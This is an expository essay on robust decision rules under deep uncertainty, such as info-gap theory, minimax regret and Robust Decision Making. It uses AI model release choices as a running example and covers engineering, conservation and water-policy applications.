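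That is true of the comparison but less clearly true of the choice. Suppose Brown's three biologists work as a team and another university is about to hire all of them, while Swarthmore's biologist plans to stay for life. Brown can still lose more professors before the student suffers, yet the student might sensibly choose Swarthmore. Counting departures is a good guide only if Brown is less likely to lose three biologists than Swarthmore is to lose one. This is usually the case, but saying so is a judgement about likelihood, even though it needs no numbers.

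The argument for robust satisficing is stronger when the options have similar estimated value. A student may rate several excellent colleges about equally, yet the colleges may differ in how good they would be if something went wrong. Robustness then gives the student a reason to choose one over the others. Robust satisficing also suits people with a definite need. Someone who wants $1 million at retirement can ask which investments would provide it under the widest range of conditions, and these may not be the ones with the highest expected return.

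A critic could reply that the investor should include risk in the utility function and maximize that. Schwartz and colleagues answer that the new function would depend on estimates of risk, which may also be wrong by an unknown amount. The investor could then ask how wrong those estimates could be before the result became unacceptable.

### When is the more robust option likelier to succeed?

In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim proves "proxy theorems", which give conditions under which the more robust option is also more likely to meet the outcome threshold. When these conditions hold, a decision maker can raise the probability of success by choosing the more robust option, without knowing what that probability is.

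In the simplest theorem, the outcome depends on a single uncertain number and either only worsens or only improves as that number rises. Neither the uncertainty sets nor the true probabilities may depend on which option the decision maker chooses.

The release example meets these conditions if u has the same probabilities under full and staged release. With a threshold of 40, staged release succeeds whenever full release does, so staged release is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are. With a threshold of 62, full release succeeds up to u = 1.9 and staged release only up to 1.6, so full release is at least as likely to succeed. Robust optimization at h = 3 still picks staged release. Ben-Haim concludes that when a proxy theorem holds, robust satisficing is never a worse bet than a worst-case rule. This is right if it doesn't matter how far a failure falls below the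 threshold.

The theorem holds in his example of an animal looking for food before nightfall. With his figures, the animal has one hour left at a site that reliably yields 1 unit of energy an hour. Another site should yield about 1.1, but that estimate is very uncertain. Suppose the animal can move after 0.1 or 0.4 hours. If it needs 0.9 units to survive the night, moving early works only if the new site yields at least 0.89 units an hour, while moving late works if it yields at least 0.83. Moving late is therefore more robust and more likely to keep the animal alive. If it needs 1.05 units, the new site must yield at least 1.06 after an early move and 1.08 after a late one, so moving early is better.

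In both examples, the ranking of the options doesn't depend on probabilities, because the more robust option succeeds in every case where the other one does, and in some further cases. Comparing the cutoffs is enough to show this, without an estimate or a horizon of uncertainty.

The theorem can fail when the choice affects what is likely. Ben-Haim gives an abstract example that one can read as a decision about safeguards. Suppose a developer can install one layer of safeguards or two, and harm must not exceed 1 unit. The developer worries that a more complex system could go further wrong, so it uses uncertainty sets for harm that run from 0 to h with one layer and from 0 to 2h with two. The robustness is then 1 for one layer and 0.5 for two. But suppose harm follows an exponential distribution and the second layer cuts average harm from 1 unit to 0.5. The chance of staying within the limit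 is about 63 percent with one layer and 86 percent with two. Under info-gap theory, the developer would choose one layer even though it is less likely to succeed, because the second layer widens the developer's uncertainty sets while narrowing the true distribution.

This can't happen when the sets match the probabilities in a way Ben-Haim calls coherence. His general theorem is that the two rankings agree exactly when the sets and the probabilities are coherent, provided the result depends on one uncertain number in the way described. A developer can't check for coherence without knowing something about the probabilities. Ben-Haim replies that trial and error can lead decision makers to coherent sets, because those who use them survive more often. That may explain the habits of animals that search for food every day, but it is little help to a developer releasing a model with new abilities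 for the first time.

Sometimes the relative sizes of the errors are enough to justify robust satisficing. Suppose one option should yield 70 points, with a typical error of 10, and another should yield 60, with a typical error of 4. If the threshold is 50, the first option has a margin of 2 typical errors and the second a margin of 2.5. The second is more robust, and it is also more likely to meet the threshold if the errors of both options have the same distribution once divided by their typical size, whatever that distribution is.

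The condition most likely to fail for an AI release is that the probabilities don't depend on the choice. Full release may attract attackers whom a staged release would screen out. Suppose u has a 30 percent chance of exceeding 1.9 under full release, but only a 10 percent chance of exceeding 1.6 under staged release. With a threshold of 62, full release is still more robust, but staged release is more likely to succeed. With a threshold of 40, full release's tendency to attract attackers would only strengthen the case for staged release.

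### Robustness as a share of futures

Analysts who use Robust Decision Making usually measure robustness instead by the share of a range of futures in which an option performs acceptably. If u could be anything from 1 to 11 and the threshold is 40, full release is satisfactory over 20 percent of the range and staged release over 50 percent.

The same measure can be applied to probability distributions, so that an option's robustness is the share of admissible distributions (those the evidence doesn't rule out) under which its expected value is satisfactory. Suppose u is either 1 or 5, and p is the probability that it is 5. Full release has an expected value of 80 - 80p and staged release 65 - 20p. If every value of p is admissible and the threshold is 50, full release is satisfactory for p up to 0.375 and staged release for p up to 0.75. If every value of p also gets equal weight, full release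 has a robustness of 37.5 percent and staged release 75 percent.

Mogensen and Thorstad trace this idea to the domain criterion, which Starr proposed in 1966. It also gives every possible assignment of probabilities equal weight, but picks the option that is best, rather than satisfactory, under the largest share of them. Full release is best when p is below 0.25 and staged release is best when p is above it, so the criterion picks staged release, which is best under 75 percent of the assignments.

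In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed a measure for the first step in a long plan:

robustness of a first step = acceptable final outcomes still within reach / all acceptable final outcomes

Suppose a developer can identify ten acceptable long-run outcomes. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta measure an option's robustness as the share of these outcomes it leaves possible. If staged release leaves eight, its robustness is 0.8. If full release, which the developer can't undo, leaves four, its robustness is 0.4. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta pointed out that this measure ranks options as expected utility does if every outcome is equally probable, an acceptable outcome is worth 1 and any other is worth 0.

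### Do probabilities come back in?

That equivalence is awkward for anyone who adopted robustness to avoid probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is appealing because it tacitly uses the probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

Philosophers sometimes picture a set of admissible distributions as a committee whose members each hold one of the distributions. One rule permits any option that at least one member ranks first. In the example, this permits both full release and staged release, because one is better when p is small and the other when p is large. A stricter rule permits only options that every member ranks first, and here it permits nothing. Other rules consider only the members who are most pessimistic or most optimistic about an option. The intuition behind robustness is that an option is a poor choice if most of the committee rejects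 it, but "most" is undefined until we specify how much each part of the committee counts.

If those weights are probabilities, an argument from the statistician Leonard Savage applies. Someone who assigns a probability to each value of p can use those probabilities to average the values into a single p, so the developer might as well have used expected utility from the start. Equal weights on every p from 0 to 1, for example, give an average of 0.5, at which full release is worth 40 and staged release 55.

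Mogensen and Thorstad's partial answer is that weights on distributions are probabilities only if exactly one of the distributions is correct. The philosopher James Joyce argues that incomplete evidence justifies an equally incomplete opinion, which only the whole set of distributions represents. On that view no single distribution is correct, so a distribution's weight isn't the probability that it is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure this will persuade people, since counting distributions may seem reasonable only because people tacitly assume that one of them is correct. Writers on deep uncertainty also often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct distribution exists.

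This answer isn't available when the analyst counts futures, as is more common. Exactly one value of u will turn out to be true, so giving equal weight to equal parts of the range from 1 to 11 is hard to distinguish from saying that u is equally likely to fall in any of them. Mogensen and Thorstad find it harder in this case to escape the charge of using probabilities implicitly.

The choice of weights matters only for some comparisons. With a threshold of 40, staged release is satisfactory in every case where full release is, so its share of satisfactory cases is at least as large under any weights, and nobody has to defend equal ones. Neither the release with an alarm nor the one without is satisfactory in every case where the other is, so a developer choosing between them should at least report which weights would change the recommendation.

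### Why settle for good enough?

Someone can seek robustness without satisficing, as Starr's criterion shows. Simon argued for satisficing because people can't search through every option, but a developer comparing three known options doesn't need to search. Mogensen and Thorstad look to voting theory for a better reason.

Suppose voters are choosing between a carbon tax and a policy that combines a tax with subsidies. If 60 percent prefer the combined policy and each person votes for one option, it wins 60 to 40. Now suppose the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, one with larger subsidies and one with smaller, and its supporters split equally between them. The carbon tax wins with 40 percent against 30 for each version, although nobody has changed their mind about it. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, avoids this because most supporters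 of one version would presumably approve of the other.

Starr's criterion works like plurality voting, since it ranks each option by the share of distributions on which it is best. If the developer lists four slightly different versions of staged release, each best on an equal part of the 75 percent of distributions where staged release beats full release, then each version has less than 19 percent and full release wins with 25 percent. Robust satisficing works like approval voting. With a threshold of 50, each version is satisfactory on about 75 percent of the distributions, so listing more of them doesn't help full release. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this important because analysts can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

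The advantage depends on a fixed threshold. In Robust Decision Making studies, an option usually counts as satisfactory in a given future if its regret is small, where regret is how far it falls short of the best option available in that future. Adding an option can then change which of the others ranks highest. In the following invented example, an option is satisfactory if it is within 10 points of the best.

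| Option | Futures 1 and 2 | Futures 3 and 4 | Future 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Limited release | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Release without safeguards | 58 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer considers only the first two options, limited release is satisfactory in all five futures and broad release in four. Adding the release without safeguards raises the best result in futures 1 and 2 to 58, 13 points above limited release. Limited release is then satisfactory in only three futures, so broad release ranks first with four, even though the added option is satisfactory in only two. With a fixed threshold of 40 points, limited release ranks first with or without the added option.

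Mogensen and Thorstad also argue for a fixed threshold on the grounds that a catastrophe is bad even if nobody could have prevented it. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that no policy could have stopped it. Lempert and his co-authors defend using regret by arguing that decision makers don't want their choices to look foolish later. Mogensen and Thorstad give this concern less weight than the problem of added options.

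A fixed threshold has a weakness too, because it doesn't distinguish between options in futures where they all fail. Suppose the developer sets a limit on total harm from AI, and in some futures a rival's model exceeds that limit by itself. In those futures, the rule ignores how much further harm each of the developer's options would add, while regret would still reflect it.

Mogensen and Thorstad call one limit of the voting argument the strongest obstacle to justifying satisficing this way: approval voting may be better than voting for one favourite and still be worse than another method that needs no threshold. One such method scores each option by its average expected value across the distributions, weighted equally. Full release would then score 40 and staged release 55, as they do under expected utility with p = 0.5. Adding more versions of staged release wouldn't change those scores.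 The analogy with voting therefore supports expected utility at least as well as it supports robust satisficing.

Satisficing can also seem to permit pointless losses. Suppose a second version of staged release lacks a useful feature, which lowers its value by 5 points when u is below 4 and makes no difference otherwise. With a threshold of 40, both versions have a robustness of 5, so info-gap theory ranks them equally. But the second version is dominated, meaning that the first is never worse and is sometimes better. The philosopher Michael Slote holds that it can be rational to accept a good enough result even when choosing a better one would have no downside. Mogensen and Thorstad don't need to go that far, because they can treat robust satisficing as a requirement and use other grounds to choose among the options that meet it.

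*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports near-consensus that decision makers should discard dominated options first, if they can identify them without using any resources. Doing so never conflicts with robust satisficing. An option that dominates another meets the threshold wherever the other does, so the dominated option can't be more robust.

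### Minimax regret and expected utility as rivals

Minimax regret uses regret without any threshold. Savage suggested it in 1951 because he found Wald's maximin too pessimistic. The rule is:

min over options of [ max over u in the uncertainty set of (best available value at u - value(option, u)) ]

At h = 3, the largest regret for full release is 30 points, when u is 4. The largest regret is 15 points for staged release and 70 for holding back, both when u is 1. Minimax regret therefore picks staged release, as robust optimization does, but minimax regret favors caution only at higher levels of uncertainty than robust optimization does.

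| Rule | Full release | Staged release | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust optimization | h below 1 | h from 1 to 11 | h above 11 |
| Minimax regret | h below 2 | h from 2 to 25 | h above 25 |

Minimax regret is open to the same objection as a regret-based threshold. At h = 3, suppose the developer adds an unrestricted release worth 150 - 40u. It would be worth 110 points at the estimate, which raises the largest regret of staged release to 45. The largest regret is still 30 for full release and is 60 for the unrestricted release, so minimax regret now picks full release. A defender could say that the new option reveals a real disadvantage of staged release, since the developer could have had 110 points. But the developer has learned nothing new about how full and staged release compare.

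Minimax regret is more attractive when the decision maker can mix options. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers a planner who can give different people different treatments. Suppose an old AI model is worth between 50 and 60 points per user and a new one between 30 and 90. Maximin keeps everyone on the old model, whose worst result is better. If everyone must use the same model, minimax regret picks the new one, because the planner could lose at most 30 points by choosing it and 40 by keeping the old one. If the planner can divide the users, Manski's formula is:

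share given the new model = 40 / (40 + 30), or about 57 percent

The largest possible regret then falls to about 17 points per user, because neither mistake affects everyone. A partial release of an AI model has this advantage only if the harm is limited to the people who use it. For example, a cyberattack that one user carries out with the new model can harm people who never used it.

Dominitz and Manski ask whether AI could surpass people at making decisions with missing data. They think intelligence in these decisions lies in choosing a realistic set of possible states, and they don't consider someone who follows minimax regret more intelligent than someone who follows maximin or expected utility. As of May 2026, they saw no indication that systems based on machine learning would outperform people at choosing such a set. They criticise a definition of universal intelligence by the AI researchers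 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over all environments and gives simpler ones more weight. This is a form of expected utility, and Dominitz and Manski know of no serious reason to think that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

Their method for missing data shows how much depends on the set of states. Suppose a developer's tests cover 80 percent of the ways people will use a model, and 1 percent of the tested uses cause harm. If the developer knows nothing about the other uses, all of them could cause harm, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.8 + 20 = 20.8 percent. In the release example, u could be anything up to 20.8. Repeating the same tests wouldn't lower that limit. But if the developer can defend assuming that untested uses are at most five times as harmful as tested ones, the overall rate is at most 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 percent, and u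 is at most 1.8.

With the wider range, robust optimization recommends holding back and minimax regret recommends staged release. With the narrower range, full release is better than staged release at every value of u, so staged release is dominated and the developer would discard it before applying either rule. If the assumption about untested uses is wrong, the developer has ruled out a safer option before either rule could compare it with full release.

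That step can be made less abrupt by letting states be partly possible. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) gives each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1. The decision maker multiplies the regret in each state by that state's degree of membership and then applies minimax regret. The same adjustment works badly for maximin. If u = 5 has zero membership, every option scores zero there, and if no option has a negative value elsewhere, zero is the worst score for all of them. Maximin then can't choose between them, even though the state that caused the tie is impossible.

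Degrees of membership can still affect the decision in much the same way as probabilities. Suppose u = 1 has full membership and u = 5 has membership m. The weighted regret is 45m for full release and 15 for staged release, so the developer should choose full release if m is below one third. If the two degrees of membership are rescaled to add up to 1, that cutoff becomes 25 percent, which is also the probability of u = 5 at which the two options have equal expected utility. A developer that can't defend a probability of 25 percent may find a membership of one third just as hard to defend.

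Dominitz and Manski also allow for a state that nobody has described, and set bounds on how good or bad the result could be there. The developer can therefore include harms that no test measured, provided it can defend a limit on how bad they could be.

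## What happened when these rules were used in engineering and public policy?

Most published applications of robust satisficing and robust optimization report how decisions performed in a model, and only a few concern a decision that someone went on to make. This is because nobody can rerun fifty years of climate policy with a different tax, whereas an engineer can load a structure until it breaks to find out whether a robust design was worth its cost.

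### Trusses and power networks

A truss is a framework of bars, as in a crane or a railway bridge. Its designer divides a fixed amount of material among the possible bars to make the structure as stiff as possible. In the 1990s Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski showed that a truss optimized only for its expected loads can give way under a small force from another direction, because the optimization puts no material into bars that the expected loads don't need. They instead used robust optimization, adding every small force up to a chosen size to the set of loads and looking for the design that was stiffest under the worst load in that set.

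A small invented example shows the effect. A vertical bar with a units of material and a horizontal bar with b units hold a joint, and there are 100 units in total. The joint's compliance, a measure of how much it gives way, is:

compliance = (vertical force)² / a + (sideways force)² / b

If the designer considers only the expected load, a vertical force of 10, the best design puts all the material into the vertical bar. Its compliance is 1, but it can't resist even a slight sideways push. If the designer also guards against sideways forces of up to 1, the best design puts about 91 units of material into the vertical bar and 9 into the other. The compliance is then 1.1 under the expected load and at most 1.21 with a sideways force added. Preventing collapse under a sideways push therefore reduces stiffness under the expected load by about a tenth.

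Robust optimization is easy to apply here because the designer can use mechanics to calculate the effect of each force, and only the size of the stray forces is uncertain. An AI developer has no comparable laws for predicting harm after release from test results.

Operators of electricity networks know the physics too, but they don't know how much sunshine or demand there will be tomorrow. *Robust Operation of Distribution Networks* (Xiong, Boskos and colleagues, 2026) used info-gap theory to plan a day's operation of a simulated network with 33 connection points. The options are schedules for generators, batteries and purchases from the main grid, which the operator can adjust once it sees the actual conditions. The requirement is that the day cost no more than $259,635, which is 25 percent more than it would cost if the forecasts were right.

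In the usual info-gap model, every quantity can miss its forecast by the same percentage, and the most robust schedule tolerates errors of 18.4 percent. This scaling fails when a forecast is zero, since any percentage of zero is zero. For one hour with a solar forecast of zero, the model allowed no error, although the panels had produced power in more than half of the past records for that hour.

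Xiong and colleagues replaced the percentage with a confidence level. For each hour, they used about a year of data to find the shortest range that contained a given share of likely values, then looked for the largest share they could cover within the budget. They applied robust satisficing by solving a series of robust optimization problems at different confidence levels. The largest share they found was 69.1 percent. The worst-case cost at that level was $260,473, slightly over the budget but within the solver's tolerance.

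They then tried the schedules on 100 new scenarios. They also tested stochastic programming, which minimizes average cost over a sample of scenarios. A penalty action means cutting off customers or wasting solar power.

| Method | Average total cost | Penalty actions |
|---|---|---|
| Info-gap with confidence levels | $233,852 | 0 |
| Usual info-gap | $244,781 | 12 |
| Stochastic programming | $234,069 | 6 |

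The new method cost 4.5 percent less than the usual info-gap model. Its $218 advantage over stochastic programming is negligible, because adjustment costs typically varied by about $9,000 from one scenario to another. That advantage also depends on a setting for how far errors in different hours can occur together. At four of the five other values that Xiong and colleagues tried, the new method cost more than stochastic programming. A better argument for the new method is that it needed no penalty actions.

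An earlier version, in *Two-Stage Robust Optimal Operation of Distribution Networks* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), lowered the average cost of adjustments by 6.7 percent compared with an existing method, again in simulation. Both versions need relevant past data to improve on plain info-gap theory, and under deep uncertainty people may not have such data.

### The Sumatran rhino

By the mid-1980s the Sumatran rhino survived only in a few small populations. In 1987 Lynn Maguire and colleagues compared ways of saving the species, and captive breeding had the highest expected utility. When conservationists tried it, rhino numbers did not increase, and capturing animals harmed at least some of the wild populations. *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management* (Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2005) reanalysed a simplified version of the decision with info-gap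 theory.

The analysis covered three options and four possible causes of decline. Each entry under an option is the estimated probability that the population survives for 30 years.

| Cause of decline | Probability of cause | Captive breeding | New reserve | Moving animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Habitat loss | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
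| Disease | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected value | | 0.195 | 0.14 | 0.095 |

Captive breeding has the best expected value, but it does very badly against the most likely cause, demographic accidents. These are chance events, such as a run of male births, that can wipe out a small population. Regan and colleagues let every number in the table be wrong by up to the same fraction, h, while keeping the sum of the causes' probabilities at 1. They report that the new reserve overtakes captive breeding once h reaches about 0.15. Managers who require an expected survival probability of 0.12 should choose captive breeding, while those who require only 0.07 should choose the reserve, which then has a robustness of about 0.34.

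Recalculating from the published table gives a different crossing point. In the worst case, every survival probability falls by the fraction h, and as much probability as possible moves to demographic accidents. The worst-case values are then:

captive breeding: (1 - h) × (0.195 - 0.185h)

new reserve: (1 - h) × (0.14 - 0.05h)

These are equal at h = 0.41, not 0.15. With a required survival probability of 0.07, the two options have nearly the same robustness, about 0.41. With a requirement of 0.12, captive breeding is still more robust. The reversal that Regan and colleagues describe occurs only for managers who would accept a survival probability of about 7 percent or less, even though the best option offers an estimated 19.5 percent.

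The failure of captive breeding is weak evidence for info-gap theory. Regan and colleagues already knew the outcome when they did their analysis. They chose the survival probabilities subjectively, as an illustration, and say they do not mean to replace the original study. They also give several possible reasons for the failure, including missing causes and bad luck, but their analysis deals only with errors in the numbers.

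Payne, Dixon and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Sumatran Rhinoceros* that conservation strategies from the 1960s onwards sped up the decline because they did not address its root cause, a lack of successful reproduction. If they are right, a new reserve could have failed too. The analysts could not have discovered this by widening h by any amount, because the table doesn't list that cause separately and h covers only errors in the listed numbers.

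### How Robust Decision Making works

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is meant to find more of these gaps by examining many futures and letting people revise the options. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps. First, decision makers and analysts agree on goals, options and uncertainties. Second, the analysts run a model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. Third, they look for the conditions that separate a policy's successes from its failures. Finally, the decision makers weigh the tradeoffs between policies, or return to the first step with a better policy to test.

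Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, used this approach to compare three policies for reducing carbon dioxide emissions.

- The tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5 percent a year. It drops back to $100 if the economy stops growing.
- The subsidy pays 40 percent of the cost of low-emission energy technology. It ends when the technology has half the market, or after 15 years if it has less than a fifth.
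- The combined policy uses both.

Their model simulates businesses choosing between energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The businesses want different things from a technology and learn about it from those already using it. The technology may also become cheaper as more of them adopt it. The model has more than 40 parameters, many of them poorly known. Robalino and Lempert searched for combinations of parameter values and found 1,611 that roughly reproduced the energy market and emissions of 1995 without making new technologies spread faster than seems possible from past experience.

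Robalino and Lempert used these 1,611 combinations to find out which parameters most affected the market share of low-emission technology in 2045. They then compared the three policies over a grid of values for four of those parameters and for the damage from climate change, holding the other parameters at their averages. They measured each policy's regret in expected economic output from 1995 to 2045.

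The combined tax and subsidy did better than the tax alone if businesses had varied preferences and either the technology's cost fell substantially with use or businesses learned a lot from each other. Early buyers then help later ones by making the technology cheaper and better understood, but receive only part of that benefit themselves. A subsidy encourages the businesses most willing to go first, while a tax raises costs for all businesses, including those unlikely to switch. If these effects were small, the tax alone was best, as standard economics predicts. Robalino and Lempert found no case in which the subsidy alone was a workable response.

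The combined policy gained most when businesses cared very little or very much about risk. When they care little, the technology spreads anyway and a cheap subsidy speeds it up. When they care a lot, a few bad early experiences could put others off, so it is worth paying to get adoption started.

Robalino and Lempert considered probabilities only after this. They calculated how likely the favourable conditions would have to be for the combined policy to be the better choice, rather than estimating how likely they were. Odds of about 1 to 2 were enough. People who disagree about the probability can still agree on the policy if all their estimates are above that threshold. In the release example, the threshold for choosing staged release was a 25 percent probability that u is 5 rather than 1.

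The last step was to search about 5,000 points outside the grid for counterexamples. In that search, the tax alone also did better if businesses did not learn from each other, if they learned little and all had the same preferences, or if energy costs had no effect on growth. At some other points, the results varied too much by chance to show which policy was better. A search like this can still miss exceptions.

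The ranking still depends on the model and on the list of policies. Robalino and Lempert say their model is almost certainly a poor representation of how real businesses learn. Mogensen and Thorstad's objection to regret also applies, because adding a fourth policy could change how the first three compare. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) still uses a choice between carbon taxes and technology subsidies to demonstrate RDM, which shows that the example is useful for teaching. But nobody has compared the simulated gains with the results of an actual policy.

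### A water plan that could change

An RDM study in California did lead to a decision. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing region east of Los Angeles. Its 2005 plan relied on much more groundwater and recycled water, and did not account for climate change. From 2007, RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated cases with different assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate.

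The plan failed in about 120 cases. According to Lempert and colleagues, most of these failures combined three conditions: at least 10 percent less rain, at least a 3 percent drop in the share of rain that reached the region's aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. Any one of these conditions alone did little damage. The agency could therefore watch for this combination instead of arguing about which climate forecast was right.

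RAND then added a rule to the plan that every five years, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take further action if the gap had grown beyond a set limit. This rule alone reduced the number of failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of water for dry years, and this version failed in 25 cases. Adding every proposed improvement would have prevented almost all the failures, but the agency judged this too hard to carry out.

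Most of the improvement came from redesigning the plan, not from a rule for ranking plans. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, found something similar in a standard test problem where a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake that could suddenly and permanently deteriorate. Policies that responded to the state of the lake were more robust than fixed ones. But the more weight robustness had in the search, the worse the policies did in individual reference scenarios, and making them adaptive did not reduce this loss of performance.

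A staged AI release has the same advantage only if the developer can act in time. A water agency can respond to a gradual decline in rainfall, but a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

### Do info-gap theory and RDM give the same advice?

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied both methods to the question of how quickly to cut greenhouse gas emissions when warming might trigger abrupt climate change and people may learn more about that danger over time. The two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". Hall and colleagues found that the methods differ in the order of their analytical steps, in how they treat gains and losses, and in how they use imprecise probabilities. For example, info-gap theory assesses windfalls separately through opportuneness, whereas a regret measure counts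 a missed gain as a loss.

The methods' results differed more in a 2013 study of London's water supply by Evgenii Matrosov and colleagues, in which each method selected a different best plan. The researchers also identified a practical weakness in info-gap analyses that increase all the errors together, because these analyses miss many combinations, such as a severe drought in a year of ordinary demand.

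Roach, Kapelan and colleagues, in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, tried to fix this weakness in a study of northern Sussex, in southern England. The water company could choose among reservoirs, pipelines, water re-use schemes and other projects, and start each in any of five decades. The researchers combined 72 supply scenarios with 4 demand scenarios to get 288 futures. They scored shortages by multiplying the share of days with a shortage by the total deficit in millions of litres. Over the previous 50 years, the system would have had 20 days of shortage and a total deficit of 388 million litres, a score of 0.425. Customers had found that service acceptable, so every plan had to score 0.425 or lower.

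Roach and colleagues' info-gap analysis started from a moderately severe future and spread outwards to neighbouring ones until every route ended in a failure. They compared it with a method they call robust optimization, which searched for the cheapest plans that met the requirement in a given share of all 288 futures, rather than for the plan with the best worst case. That makes it closer to the measure RDM analysts use.

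At every level of robustness, the info-gap plans cost more, partly because of how info-gap analysis measures robustness. It counts only the acceptable futures that its search reaches, so a plan's info-gap score cannot exceed its share of all acceptable futures.

The info-gap search missed some of them because it stops at the first future in which a plan fails. A plan might fail in a future with an early drought, yet succeed in one that ranks as more severe but has its drought later, after new water sources have opened. The search may never reach that second future. The same problem arose with the invented release with an alarm, but here it occurs in a realistic planning model.

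The two methods also favoured different projects. Info-gap theory often selected a large reservoir at the start, which protects against early droughts. The other method more often began with a cheaper scheme to re-use treated waste water and added other sources later. The better choice depends on how much an early drought matters compared with the other futures. Counting futures gives them all equal weight, while in the info-gap search the futures that happen to lie near the starting point determine the result. Starting from a milder or harsher future made little difference to the plans that scored above 50 percent, so in this study the order of the futures mattered more than the initial estimate.

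Despite these differences, both methods often selected projects already in the water company's plan, and both produced plans that added more water earlier than the company intended.

### Did the decisions turn out better?

The Californian agency changed its plan after an RDM study, and Lempert and colleagues say that many other water agencies have since begun to use the method. They also say that a RAND analysis influenced the US Congress, which debated in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance and then renewed it. Two government bodies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but both had assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption along with 16 others and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero.

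These accounts are good evidence that officials can use RDM and that it can uncover an assumption a forecast depends on. But they come from the method's developers, who had reason to pick successes. Congress might have renewed the guarantee without the analysis, and the accounts don't show that the water agency or taxpayers ended up better off than they would have with a different method.

For long-term policy, that kind of evidence is scarce because people see only one future, and only for the option they chose. Suppose the agency's costs stay within its goal until 2030. The old plan might have succeeded too, since it met the goal in about 80 of the 200 simulated cases, compared with 175 for the revised plan. A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because the revised plan was never supposed to work in every case. The results also arrive decades later, after the agency has changed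 the plan for other reasons. In the rhino case, people know what happened after captive breeding, but not what a new reserve would have achieved.

Decisions that people repeat often are much easier to study. A network operator could schedule some days with info-gap theory and others with stochastic programming, and have hundreds of results to compare within a year. Xiong and colleagues' 100 scenarios imitate such a trial, but a field trial would also show whether the model of the network was right. AI developers could similarly apply different rules to small, frequent updates and compare the incidents that follow. For the first release of a model with new abilities, they would have the water agency's problem, because they would see only one outcome and couldn't tell what the other options would have led to.

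## Which rule did better in side-by-side tests?

In a simulation, researchers can see what every option would have led to, which they can't do after a real release. They work out what each rule recommends from the same sample of data, then score both recommendations on new data. Most of these tests compare the fragility form of robust satisficing, which limits the shortfall from a target, with distributionally robust optimization, which guards against every distribution within a chosen radius of the data.

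The claim that robust satisficing does better on new data comes from Long, Sim and Zhou, who invented the fragility rule. In *Robust Satisficing*, they tested the rule on an investment portfolio and on a lot-sizing problem, in which a company decides how much stock to keep at several sites before it knows the demand. They found that the rule improved results on new data by a variety of measures, and concluded that it reduces the "optimizer's curse", in which the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint because a lucky error in that estimate often helped it rank first.

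Ramachandra and colleagues, who include Sim, later wrote that the robust satisficing solutions in those tests "dominate" the distributionally robust ones. They don't define the word, but they apply it to whole families of solutions, which come from varying the target or the radius. They probably mean that for any radius, some target gives results at least as good on every measure. Even so, someone who has to pick one target in advance can still do worse with a badly chosen target than with a well-chosen radius.

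Their own portfolio study can't support the claim, because it doesn't include robust optimization. They simulated 100 observations of returns on eight assets, most of which had a small chance of a large loss. They compared robust satisficing with two methods that don't allow for error in the sample: maximizing average utility over the 100 observations, and Harry Markowitz's standard method, which balances average return against variance. For a mildly risk-averse investor, both of those methods put all the money in the asset with the best average in the sample. Robust satisficing spread the money across assets and did better at all 16 combinations of settings the researchers tried. Its lead seemed to grow with the investor's aversion to risk. The study is good evidence for allowing for error in a small sample, which robust optimization also does.

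Ramachandra and colleagues also cite a fairer comparison, which Sim and two co-authors made in 2021 on well-known machine learning data sets. Sim's team chose both the target and the radius by cross-validation, which means trying each setting on all but one part of the data, scoring it on the part left out, repeating this for every part, and keeping the setting with the best average score. Robust satisficing generally did better, although two of its inventors, Sim and Zhou, helped run the test.

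### Why the choice of setting matters more than the rule

Wang, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, give a short proof that limits what such tests can show. When results are costs, one can write distributionally robust optimization as:

choose an option, a target and a number k to make target + k × radius as small as possible, subject to the robust satisficing constraint

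Suppose the solution has a target of 50 and a k of 3. If another option met the constraint at the same target with a k of 2, its target + k × radius would be smaller, so the original solution would not have been the best. The solution therefore has the lowest possible k at a target of 50, which makes it the robust satisficing choice for that target.

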